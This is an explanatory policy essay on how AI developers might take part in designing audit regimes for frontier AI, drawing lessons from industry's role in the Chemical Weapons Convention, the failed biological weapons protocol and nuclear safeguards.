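# Industry participation in designing audit and verification regimes for AI developers

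## What is an audit regime for AI developers, and where can industry take part in its design?

An audit regime for AI developers is an arrangement under which outsiders check the safety claims of companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called frontier developers. Laws that single them out do so by the computing power they use and often by their revenue. Accountants already check the books of listed companies, and inspectors test aircraft and food. For AI, governments are still working out who should check what, with help from the companies that will be checked.

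California already has two laws on AI auditors, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). One sets standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government recognises as fit to assess AI developers. The other creates a registry of evaluators. The state has not yet settled what an audit must contain, and Newsom has asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit.

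### The five parts of a regime

A verification regime has five parts: a standard to test against, access to the evidence, a verifier who does the work, a report, and a consequence if the report is bad. The *AI Accountability Policy Report*, issued in 2024 by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, uses a shorter chain in which the flow of information supports independent evaluations, and these lead to consequences such as liability. The five-part breakdown makes industry's role easier to follow, because a company can accept one part of a regime and fight another.

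Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop a chatbot from helping an amateur carry out a large cyberattack. Nobody can check a claim stated that loosely. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make it checkable. Its top claim is that, with the safeguards on, the assistant does not add expected harm above some threshold T, which could be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money. It defines an amateur as someone with little or no experience and less than $30,000. It then splits the top claim into smaller ones. The requests that testers try must resemble those of real attackers. The testers must be more competent, on average, than the amateurs they stand in for. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the released product, and the developer must maintain them and fix new weaknesses before the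 risk passes T. Any of these claims can be false even if the others are true, so an auditor can start by checking one of them.

The standard in this example consists of T and the description of the amateur. Whoever sets T decides how hard the test is, and at present that is often the developer. This is because existing regulations contain few substantive standards and mostly require a company to have some kind of safety policy, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

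A tester with an ordinary customer account can see how often the chatbot refuses, but not what the model could do if the refusals failed. To test that, they need a version with the safeguards off, which only the developer can supply. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) says more generally that outsiders can do some evaluations without a developer's cooperation but sometimes need its help. They often get little help. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes limited access, limited information and short deadlines.

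The verifier could be a government institute, a non-profit or an accounting firm that hires specialists. It has to be good at breaking safeguards and free to report that it broke them. Evaluators now sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. This can create a conflict of interest, as the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out to Jefferson Public Radio.

Brundage and colleagues want the audit report to include a statement of scope (including anything the company refused to show), the level of confidence, the conclusions with the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The board would receive the full text and the public a summary. The statement of scope matters because "the safeguards held" is a much bigger claim than "the safeguards held for three weeks against testers who could not see the logs".

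Finally, the audit's result must have consequences. The developer might delay the release, a regulator might fine it, or an insurer might raise its premium. Otherwise the audit only provides information. A weak part of the regime can also undermine a strong one. For example, a strict value of T does little good if the testers only have the access of an ordinary customer. A company that wants a mild regime can therefore agree to the standard in public and later narrow the testers' access in a contract that few people read.

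### Audit, evaluation and disclosure

People use these words loosely, and the differences decide what a law obliges a company to do.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test about settings other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results get noisier as testers move from a single model to a whole product, and then to several systems that work together.

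An audit is a structured check by an outside party of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, and it ends in a report. Evaluations are one kind of evidence for it. Auditors may also read logs, interview staff and look at who approved a release. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, to cover the study of companies as well as models.)

A disclosure requirement is a duty to publish information or send it to an authority, whether or not anybody checks it. In the chatbot example, the evaluation is the attempt to get past the safeguards, and the company satisfies a disclosure requirement by publishing its own account of that attempt. An auditor checks whether the attempt happened as described, whether the testers attacked the product now on sale, and whether the result meets the standard. If legislators replace a bill's audit requirement with a disclosure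 requirement, companies may still produce many documents, but the bill no longer requires an outsider to check their claims.

### "Frontier AI Auditing" and its four levels

The fullest proposal for audits of this kind is the January 2026 paper already mentioned. It defines frontier AI auditing as outside experts verifying a frontier developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities rely on "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a researcher who tests only a public chatbot is not doing a frontier AI audit under this definition.

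The paper puts most weight on auditing the whole company. It warns of what it calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the risk. For example, the safeguards on the public chatbot may work while a version for one large customer runs with weaker filters, or the company may change a filter the week after the auditors leave.

Audits differ in how much they can rule out, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

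| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's workings, internal records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed systems; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
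| AAL-3, high | Several years; full view of all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems without safeguards | Wholly new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

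In the chatbot example, an AAL-1 auditor would spend a few weeks attacking the safeguards and would largely take the company's word for the rest. An AAL-2 auditor would also confirm that the version being tested is the one on sale, and would rerun some of the company's own tests. Neither auditor would be likely to find a secret copy with the safeguards removed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become workable by the middle of 2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. These are guesses, and the authors attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. None of the authors lists a frontier developer as an affiliation, but several work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models and could gain work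 if audits became normal. The scale is still useful for judging a negotiation. If a company persuades a legislature to settle for AAL-1, for example, auditors will probably not find out whether the company is hiding anything.

### When companies can take part

Industry's influence starts before anyone drafts a law. After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new legislation increasingly builds these voluntary documents into its reporting requirements. "They kind of write their own rules," said Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. *Frontier AI Auditing*, on which Brundage is lead author, says that early norms act as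 soft law and shape what later oversight can realistically demand.

During drafting, officials ask companies what is feasible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, consulted frontier developers when it wrote its principles for judging safeguards against misuse. The principles set out five steps. As Clymer and colleagues apply them, the developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and finally argues that the evidence is good enough. The steps give the argument a common form, but in that application the developer still picks the threshold.

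Drafters can learn from trial runs what a check costs and whether it leaks secrets. METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. They also describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK institute tested software that lets an evaluator and a developer work together without exposing each other's secrets, though only on small systems that no customer uses. Such trials are worth having, but only willing companies join them, so they are a poor guide to what an unwilling company would do.

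Companies' influence over whether a rule is adopted depends heavily on the type of rule. They can lobby a legislature but have no vote in it. A voluntary scheme exists only if companies sign it, as six firms did with the White House Accord of September 2026, so it can be no stricter than the most reluctant firm the organisers need will accept.

Implementation gets less attention than it should. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice. The developer and the evaluator usually decide this in a private contract, which gives a company that lost the argument over the code's text a second chance to get the terms it wanted.

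The next stage is revision. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) bases much of his case for letting companies go first on it. He argues that mature research on AI risk could take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments now, try them out and improve them. He suggests that critics look less at rigour and more at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it left open. The argument for speed is good, but the frequency of revision is less convincing as a measure, because a company can revise a commitment often and loosen it every time.

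### Forms of participation

Companies can have a small or large formal role in designing an audit regime. In a consultation, the government asks for comments, anyone may respond, and the government decides. NTIA's April 2023 request for comment contained 34 questions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*. It drew more than 1,400 comments from companies and advocacy groups, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). In a negotiated rulemaking, the agency brings companies and other affected groups together to negotiate the text and commits to proposing whatever they agree on. The companies therefore have something close to a veto, as do the other groups.

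Under self-regulation, the industry writes and enforces the rules itself. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the first TÜV, the German system of independent safety inspection. Because it paid for explosions, the association had a reason to inspect carefully. AI developers might not have the same reason if most of the harm from a failure fell on strangers.

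A self-regulatory organization falls between consultation and pure self-regulation. It is an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government regulator. FINRA does this for American securities brokers and NERC for the electricity grid. For AI, Brundage and colleagues prefer something closer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that supervises the auditors of listed companies. Their version would write its own standards, subject to government approval.

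### The dilemma, and what counts as capture

Developers know what an outsider can check and the effort and risk each check involves, including which logs exist, how long it takes to prepare a version of a model without safeguards, and what a dishonest tester could steal. A regulator cannot look these things up, and the science of evaluation is too young to supply a ready-made standard. But developers also gain if little is checked, because they can release sooner and risk fewer embarrassing reports. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. The same pressure probably sometimes reaches the people a company sends to discuss audit rules. Rules written without the companies may demand things nobody can do, but involving them may result in an audit that cannot find much. The Center for Democracy and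 Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

That outcome is called capture, the steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. Regulation must do both to count as capture. If the chatbot's developer asks that auditors work on its premises and use its computers, this suits the company, but the auditors can still see what they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself suggests this arrangement as a way to protect secrets. If the developer instead asks that the audit leave out versions made for large customers, the company saves money, but the auditors can't examine what may be its riskiest product. A regulator who agrees to that has moved some way toward capture, even if everyone involved meant well.

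One safeguard in the paper is to give people from outside both the AI and auditing industries a significant share of the seats on the oversight board, since auditors too have an interest in easy, repeatable work. This helps more with conflicts of interest than with the regulator's lack of information. If a developer says it cannot hand over a version of its model without safeguards because a copy might leak, it may be telling the truth or avoiding a hard test. To find out which, the regulator would need to know how good the developer's security is, and the developer holds most of that information.

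## Why did the chemical industry back inspections that the drug industry resisted?

In the 1980s chemical companies objected that outside inspectors might leave with valuable secrets, an objection AI developers now raise about inspections of their models. Governments tested the objection by staging inspections in working factories, and diplomats wrote rules to protect the secrets. The resulting treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. The main association of American chemical makers campaigned for the treaty even though it allows international inspectors into private chemical plants.

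A similar plan for biological weapons collapsed four years later. The American drug makers' association had endorsed the chemical treaty, but it opposed routine visits to biological plants, and in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Because the same association took both positions, a better explanation than a general dislike of inspectors would consider how much each set of inspections would have harmed the companies and what they stood to lose if their country stayed out of each agreement.

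### How chemical companies came to support a ban

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas in the First World War and then successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned using chemical weapons but not making them, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's study for Congress, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). During the Vietnam War, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could badly damage their reputation. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity by the early 1990s, began to support talks on a global ban. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not reduce their sales, and opposing one would have looked terrible. The association also expected to do better by helping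 to shape the treaty than by leaving it to others.

A treaty against chemical weapons has to cover ordinary factories. Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ballpoint ink, can be turned into mustard gas in a single step. Iraq obtained some 500 tons of it in 1983 and used the resulting gas against Iran and the Kurds, as Moss (2001) recounts in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. Inspectors have to go inside because satellite images can't distinguish an ink supplier from a weapons plant. Companies feared that inspectors would learn their production plans, process designs and customers' names. The teams would be multinational, so an inspector might come from a competitor's country. The Office of Technology Assessment took this fear seriously but thought inspections might add only slightly to the risk, since industrial spies had many other methods.

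How early the industry got involved depends on what counts as involvement. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes visits to chemical plants that the Pugwash movement, a network of scientists concerned with disarmament, organised alongside the treaty talks in the late 1970s. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, dates the industry's real interest to about 1986–87, when the talks sped up and a treaty suddenly seemed possible. In August 1987 the Soviet Union, which had long refused intrusive inspections, accepted short-notice inspections that governments could not refuse. Two months later the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) formally endorsed the treaty. The CMA also set up a group of senior executives from ten large companies, who met American officials regularly.

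By then governments had already built much of the framework. In 1984 the United States had submitted a draft that included intrusive inspections. Sweden had proposed in 1985 that negotiators sort chemicals by risk, and they adopted the idea the next year. The companies were therefore revising a draft that governments had written. Their endorsement also had conditions. The CMA wanted protection for commercial information, opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian plants, and said that no routine system could be foolproof.

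The two sides had their closest contact in September 1989 in Canberra, where about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. The United States and Australia had first planned the conference to discuss trade in weapons ingredients. Many developing countries thought export controls would hold back their own industries, and the response was so unenthusiastic that Australia considered cancelling, according to Moss. The organisers changed the theme to support for the treaty. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe then jointly pledged to work for a global ban, and the industry founded a forum that met in Geneva to advise the negotiators. Will Carpenter, who chaired the CMA's group of executives, later said that they had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality".

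### What the trial inspections found

Neither companies nor diplomats could know whether an inspection would expose a company's secrets until someone tried one. In 1988 the negotiators drew up guidelines for national trial inspections, in which a government sent inspectors into civilian plants on its own territory to test the draft rules. Eighteen countries reported results, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil and Hungary. Most of the inspectors went to plants that made or used chemicals that had a real civilian market but could also be made into weapons with little further processing.

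The trials revealed problems that negotiators could not have settled from Geneva. Modern plants often make several products with the same equipment, and inspectors found it hard to say which parts the rules covered. The model for site-by-site agreements did not fit these plants. The draft also had no settled procedure for resolving disputes or following up anomalies while inspectors were still on site. Bernauer also reports that checking a plant's records might reduce the need to take samples, which would have reassured companies worried about what a sample could reveal. In June 1989 West Germany tried a lighter kind of visit without a detailed agreement for the site. It concluded that inspectors could establish with a high degree of certainty, within a few hours, that a plant was doing nothing illegal.

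The CMA ran seven full trial inspections of its own at chemical plants. Because the hosts had agreed to the visits and presumably had no weapons to hide, the trials measured an inspection's burden on an honest company much better than its chance of catching a dishonest one.

The treaty's final text addresses the problems that the trials exposed, though it is hard to trace a given clause to a given trial. For plants like the ones in most of the trials, inspectors get automatic access only to specified areas of the declared plant. If something looks odd, they can ask to see other parts of the site, on terms agreed with the host. In 1989, negotiators also added an annex on confidential information that drew heavily on a French proposal. Some delegations, including Sweden's, thought it unnecessary, saying that negotiators were exaggerating the problem and that inspectors could simply ask for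 less.

The most important protection came more from military worries than commercial ones. The American draft of 1984 would have required inspections of suspicious sites "anytime, anywhere". Britain proposed that a government under suspicion could offer alternatives to full access, such as letting inspectors observe a building from outside or take samples around it. Britain then tested inspections at its own military sites, including stores of conventional ammunition. In April 1991 the United States gave up "anytime, anywhere" for something close to the British approach, which became known as managed access and lets a site protect secrets while still showing inspectors what they need. Moss reports one explanation for the change, that an unrestricted inspection might have revealed the materials used in stealth technology.

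The chemical industry, by contrast, wanted wider inspections. In 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed to the negotiators that inspectors make random visits to any chemical plant capable of making weapons agents or their ingredients, provided that the procedures protected legitimate business secrets. The negotiators widened the rules considerably, but less than the industry wanted. The United States had first favoured the proposal and then narrowed it, because it would have opened sensitive military facilities to routine visits. Some developing countries also wanted it narrower, to spare their young chemical industries.

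The companies had good selfish reasons for the proposal, even though it doesn't fit easily with the idea that they simply captured the talks, since capture would normally mean fewer inspections. The earlier draft concentrated on plants that were mostly in Western countries, and wider inspections would cover their competitors as well. Bernauer had already noticed that an inspectorate with a fixed budget would probably visit the most sensitive plants less often if it had to visit others too. By 1991 the text also contained many of the protections that the CMA had asked for in 1987, when it still opposed any expansion.

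### How the rules work

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules, or lists, according to their danger and their civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is on Schedule 2. A company whose factory makes more than a tonne of it a year must declare to its government how much it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and what it expects to do the next year. The government passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that carries out the inspections. At this stage, the inspectors have only the company's own report to rely on.

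If the factory makes more than ten tonnes a year, inspectors can visit it. After an initial visit, the government and the OPCW normally conclude a facility agreement, which the company helps to prepare. It sets the rules for that site, such as which areas the inspectors may enter and how they may take samples. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice of later inspections, which last up to 96 hours and take place at most twice a year. The inspectors check that the declaration is right and that nobody is making chemicals from Schedule 1, the most dangerous list.

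| Chemicals | Yearly output that triggers a declaration | Notice of routine inspection | Longest routine inspection | Facility agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve agents such as sarin, with little or no civilian use | 100 grams | 24 hours | Set by the facility agreement | Required |
| Schedule 2: possible agents and key ingredients, with some civilian use | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | Required unless both sides waive it |
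| Schedule 3: old agents and ingredients, with wide civilian use | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | Optional |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | 24 hours | Optional |

The thresholds spare companies a lot of work. They make sense because an army needs chemical weapons in bulk, so a plant that makes a few kilograms of an ordinary industrial chemical would be of little use in preparing for a war. Several Western governments wanted to base the thresholds on quantities that would matter in a war.

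Routine visits only reach sites that a government has declared. A member that suspects cheating elsewhere can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the OPCW's council can cancel the request only on narrow grounds, such as the request being frivolous. Managed access matters most in these inspections. Under it, the host government negotiates with the inspectors over which rooms, records and data they will see, and the company may cover sensitive equipment. The host may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to let the inspectors do their job. Because a cover can hide either an expensive catalyst or an illegal reactor, a lot depends on the good faith of the officials who decide what is relevant.

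The confidentiality rules govern what happens to information once inspectors have it. In the draft that Bernauer describes, a government could mark information as confidential, the OPCW would sort it into four levels of sensitivity, and individual inspectors would sign secrecy agreements. Inspectors also had to use the least intrusive method that would work. These rules seem to have worked. In 2008 the International Council of Chemical Associations' *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* reported no major problem with how OPCW staff protected business information. The council represents companies that would have been quick to complain, so its satisfaction is good evidence that the original fear was too strong or that the rules addressed it.

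### The Senate fight of 1997

The United States signed the convention in 1993, but the Senate still had to approve it by a two-thirds majority. On 15 April 1997 the Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on what the treaty would do to business. Its chairman, Jesse Helms, firmly opposed the treaty, and most of the witnesses agreed with him. The committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) contains the transcript.

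Frederick Webber, the CMA's president, brought a letter of support signed the day before by his board members, including executives from Dow, DuPont and Monsanto. He said the industry had begun with many of the critics' worries, had helped write the inspection and record-keeping rules, and had tested them repeatedly. Its top priority had been protecting confidential business information, and he thought it had succeeded. Only about 200 sites would face both reporting and inspection, and most belonged to CMA members, so the heaviest duties would fall mainly on the companies asking for the treaty.

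Helms had played down the association's support before Webber spoke, saying in his opening statement that the CMA represented just 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. He also quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had told the committee that "Big companies seem to get along fine with big government". Rumsfeld argued that large firms can afford the lawyers and staff that regulation requires, so the rules hinder smaller rivals. This is a serious argument about any rule that large companies help to write. It also had some support from the Office of Technology Assessment, which expected the paperwork to burden small firms proportionately more.

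The numbers made it less persuasive in this case. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department estimated that about 2,000 plant sites would have to file declarations, and that more than 90% of them made only unlisted organic chemicals. Their form was three pages long, and on one of those pages companies mostly just ticked a box for their level of production. He expected about 40 routine inspections of commercial sites a year. Webber said a third of his members had sales under $100 million. The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Industry, business support CWC* (1997) lists an association of smaller specialist producers, with more than 260 member companies, among the treaty's supporters. This was a campaign leaflet, so its figures deserve some caution, but its list of supporters was public and easy to contradict.

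The treaty's business opponents included the publisher Steve Forbes, the United States Business and Industrial Council and the owner of a California pipe manufacturer. Senator Joseph Biden, who supported the treaty, pointed out that the pipe company would face no inspections. A critic of the treaty submitted a letter from the president of Sterling Chemicals, but another Sterling executive had signed the CMA's letter supporting the treaty. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical in Houston had a more specific concern. He did not much mind the paperwork, but he worried that a knowledgeable visitor might copy his processes just by seeing how he arranged his equipment and what temperatures he used. Reinsch answered that a facility agreement could keep inspectors away from those things, and that Dixie's category faced no inspections for the first three years.

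Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made the strongest technical case against the treaty. In a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant, analysts had worked out classified details of the process from samples taken outside the building. Bailey said managed access could not prevent this, because the inspectors did not need to go inside. Reinsch said that the Defense Department had procedures to make inspectors' instruments show only relevant information. Bailey replied that a dishonest inspector could hide a sample, perhaps in a device that looked like a ballpoint pen, and analyse it elsewhere. Her point holds for a propellant plant full of military secrets, but an ordinary solvent maker would rarely have secrets worth that much effort to steal.

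Companies also stood to lose trade if the Senate rejected the convention, which restricts trade with countries that do not join. Members may not export Schedule 1 chemicals to those countries, may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them after the first three years, and need certificates of peaceful use before selling them Schedule 3 chemicals. Negotiators designed these rules to put pressure on rogue states, but the rules would have applied equally to the United States. The CMA estimated that $500–600 million a year of two-way trade was at risk. That was small beside the industry's annual exports of more than $60 billion, but it still gave companies a reason to support ratification. On 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

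### What acceptance cost

The United States approved the convention with limits. Its 1998 implementing law forbids sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad, and it lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The convention allows inspectors to use independent laboratories in several countries when on-site tests leave a question open, so the first rule removes part of that independence. The second lets a government decide when an inspection is too dangerous to allow. Arms-control specialists soon warned that other countries would claim the same exemptions, and the United States would probably have had little basis for objecting.

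Webber did not ask for these limits in his testimony. They have more to do with the fears of Bailey and the treaty's opponents in the Senate. It would be unfair to blame the chemical industry for all of them, though companies with valuable processes had no reason to oppose a ban on sending samples abroad.

Other weaknesses are easier to connect with the industry. Representatives of chemical companies helped design the short form that most sites fill in, which does not require them to name the chemicals they make. This protects trade secrets but gives inspectors little idea of where to look first. In its 2008 paper, the International Council of Chemical Associations said it had always understood routine inspections as a way to build confidence rather than to detect violations. It argued that governments with suspicions should ask for a challenge inspection rather than make routine visits more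 intensive. The council also saw unresolved problems with sampling but did not think solving them was urgent.

The industry's preferred division of labour leaves catching cheats to challenge inspections. This would be reasonable if governments used them, but none requested one in the convention's first 25 years, mainly because a request amounts to a public accusation.

The council did, however, want governments to do more on national laws. It complained that over half of the treaty's members had yet to pass the laws it required, and that countries applied different rules to mixtures. Some countries made companies declare any product containing even a trace of a listed chemical, while others let them ignore concentrations of up to 80%. Firms in strict countries therefore bore costs that their competitors in lax ones avoided. Companies that have accepted a rule often want their rivals to obey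 it too, which is one of the better arguments for involving industry in designing the rules.

### The protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no provisions for verification. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) mentions that the Clinton administration was working with other countries to expand the convention, drawing on the chemical treaty's inspection system. Talks on an additional agreement, or protocol, had begun in Geneva in 1995, and by spring 2001 the chairman had produced a full draft. It would have required governments to declare certain biological facilities, allowed visits to a random selection of them, and provided for investigations when a member suspected a violation.

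The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represented more than 100 drug companies, was willing to accept investigations of specific accusations. It opposed routine and random visits to plants that nobody suspected, and it wanted the inspected company to have the final say over what inspectors saw. Its members feared that inspections would expose confidential information and harm their reputations. Even a routine visit from weapons inspectors could start a rumour about a vaccine maker, and a clean report would not fully dispel it.

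Theft of a sample can also do more harm when the sample is alive. Someone who steals a little solvent gets only that solvent and some clues about the process, but someone who steals a few cells of a valuable production strain can grow more and may then have what the company spent years developing. Bailey's warning about hidden samples, which seemed far-fetched for most chemical plants, was much more plausible for plants that used such strains.

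The White House Working Group's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* records that the same association had endorsed the chemical treaty. The treaty's exemptions help explain why. Its rules for unlisted chemicals imposed no duties on plants that made organic chemicals by biological processes. Reinsch told the senators that this would comfort beer and wine drinkers, but it also reassured drug companies, which grow many of their products in fermentation tanks.

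Negotiators had removed other problems for drug makers years earlier. Some governments had proposed a fourth list, for highly toxic substances not yet used as weapons. Western governments disliked it because it might have covered compounds in chemical and pharmaceutical research, and the negotiators dropped it. They also relaxed a plan to confine all production of Schedule 1 chemicals to one small facility in each country. One of these chemicals, nitrogen mustard, is a cancer treatment, and the United States argued that the plan would interfere too much with the drug industry. The revised rules allowed approved sites to make up to ten kilograms a year for purposes such as medicine. PhRMA had therefore endorsed a chemical treaty whose inspectors would rarely visit its members' plants, while the biological protocol would have sent inspectors to those plants.

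In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments that the United States would not support the draft and did not think further changes could fix it. He said the draft would do little to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks ended without an agreement.

### Did early involvement make the difference?

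Early cooperation may partly explain the difference. Chemical companies helped write the rules and so supported them, while drug companies faced a text they did not trust. Trapp, who worked for the OPCW, considers the support of civil society and the chemical industry critical to ratification in many countries. In the American vote, the treaty would have failed if eight senators had changed sides. Helms's main argument was that the treaty would hurt business, and it would have been far stronger if the CMA had agreed with him. Webber could also say that his members had tried the inspections, which was better evidence than any of the opponents' predictions.

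But drug companies also took part. PhRMA advised American officials and published its positions during the talks, but it demanded a weaker protocol and in the end did not endorse it. Participation helps a company find terms it can accept if such terms exist, but otherwise it mainly helps the company object.

Perhaps there were no such terms, because biology is harder to verify. The chemical treaty depends on quantities, which mean little for something that reproduces. A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny culture, then clean the tanks and go back to making vaccine. Scientists also need dangerous germs to develop treatments, so an inspector who finds one has not necessarily found a violation. The chemical treaty's methods therefore did not transfer well, but this did not make failure certain. When Bernauer wrote in 1990, some experts were saying that a full ban on chemical weapons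 could not be verified either, and might be harder to check than any other arms agreement. Governments went ahead because they decided that imperfect inspections were better than none.

The change of government in Washington probably determined when and how firmly the United States rejected the protocol, but it explains less about why PhRMA objected, since the association had taken its position under Clinton. George W. Bush took office in January 2001, and his administration rejected the protocol six months later. A different president might have kept negotiating. Yet the Clinton administration had also tried to limit visits to biological sites, partly because of its own secret work on defence against germ weapons, and other countries had found its support lukewarm. Party politics alone is not a good guide either, because Ronald Reagan and the elder George Bush had pursued the chemical treaty,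 and a Republican Senate approved it.

Commercial interest is the explanation that best fits the companies' behaviour. A large chemical company that accepted inspections gained protection from trade restrictions, some separation from the reputation of Agent Orange, and foreign competitors bound by the same rules. In return, it accepted some paperwork and an occasional visit under an agreement it had helped prepare. The protocol, by contrast, would have opened a drug company's plants to new inspections. Its secrets were easier to steal, and it had no comparable history with weapons to make up for. The draft had no trade penalty for non-members as strong as the one in the chemical treaty, so an American company would have lost little if the United States stayed outside. Drug companies were used to regular factory visits from national regulators, but they needed those regulators' approval to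 sell their medicines, and the protocol's inspectors would have had nothing to offer them in return for access.

These explanations overlap, and with only two treaties nobody can measure how much each contributed. The difficulty of biology, for instance, partly explains the higher commercial risk. Still, the order of events in the chemical case suggests that the stakes first prompted the industry's support. The CMA's formal commitment followed the Soviet concession that made a treaty likely, and most of the trial inspections came after that. Joint work on the rules then turned a cautious endorsement into active lobbying. Drug companies never came to expect that a biological protocol would go ahead whether or not they supported it.

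## How well have rules drafted by industry worked?

Companies may accept a rule because it is sensible or because it requires little of them, so the chemical industry's support for an inspection treaty does not show that rules shaped by industry are effective. Four older arrangements have run long enough to give better evidence: the international checks on civil nuclear plants, American nuclear companies' inspections of each other, the oil industry's standard for managing offshore safety, and the chemical industry's code on pollution and accidents. For each, it helps to know who wrote the rules, what they covered and missed, and what finally made someone change them.

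### Nuclear safeguards and undeclared sites

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970. It required members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not taking uranium or plutonium from their power industries to make bombs. The treaty left the details of these checks, called safeguards, to later agreements. A committee of 40 to 50 governments met in Vienna from June 1970 to March 1971 and wrote a model agreement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/153.

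Governments drafted the rules, but those with large civil nuclear industries had a strong bargaining position. Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, a collection of essays by five of the negotiators, explains that several of them had signed the treaty but would ratify it only if the inspections were satisfactory. Ungerer, who represented West Germany, thought that if the talks in Vienna had failed, ratification would have been harder or impossible in a number of countries. Industry also had people close to the talks. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company attended many of the meetings, and said his essay tried to reflect the feelings of friends in Japanese industry and government.

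These countries feared that inspections would expose commercial secrets and slow their industries down, while countries with nuclear weapons escaped the burden. The model agreement met most of their concerns. Inspectors would normally go only to "strategic points", places in a plant where nuclear material is easiest to measure or watch. It also capped inspectors' time, from one visit a year at a small research reactor to several person-years at a large plant handling plutonium. Each country would keep its own accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA would verify them. A country could reject individual inspectors, and the system didn't cover uranium mines. The IAEA's account of the consensus lists minimal interference in peaceful nuclear work among the agreed principles.

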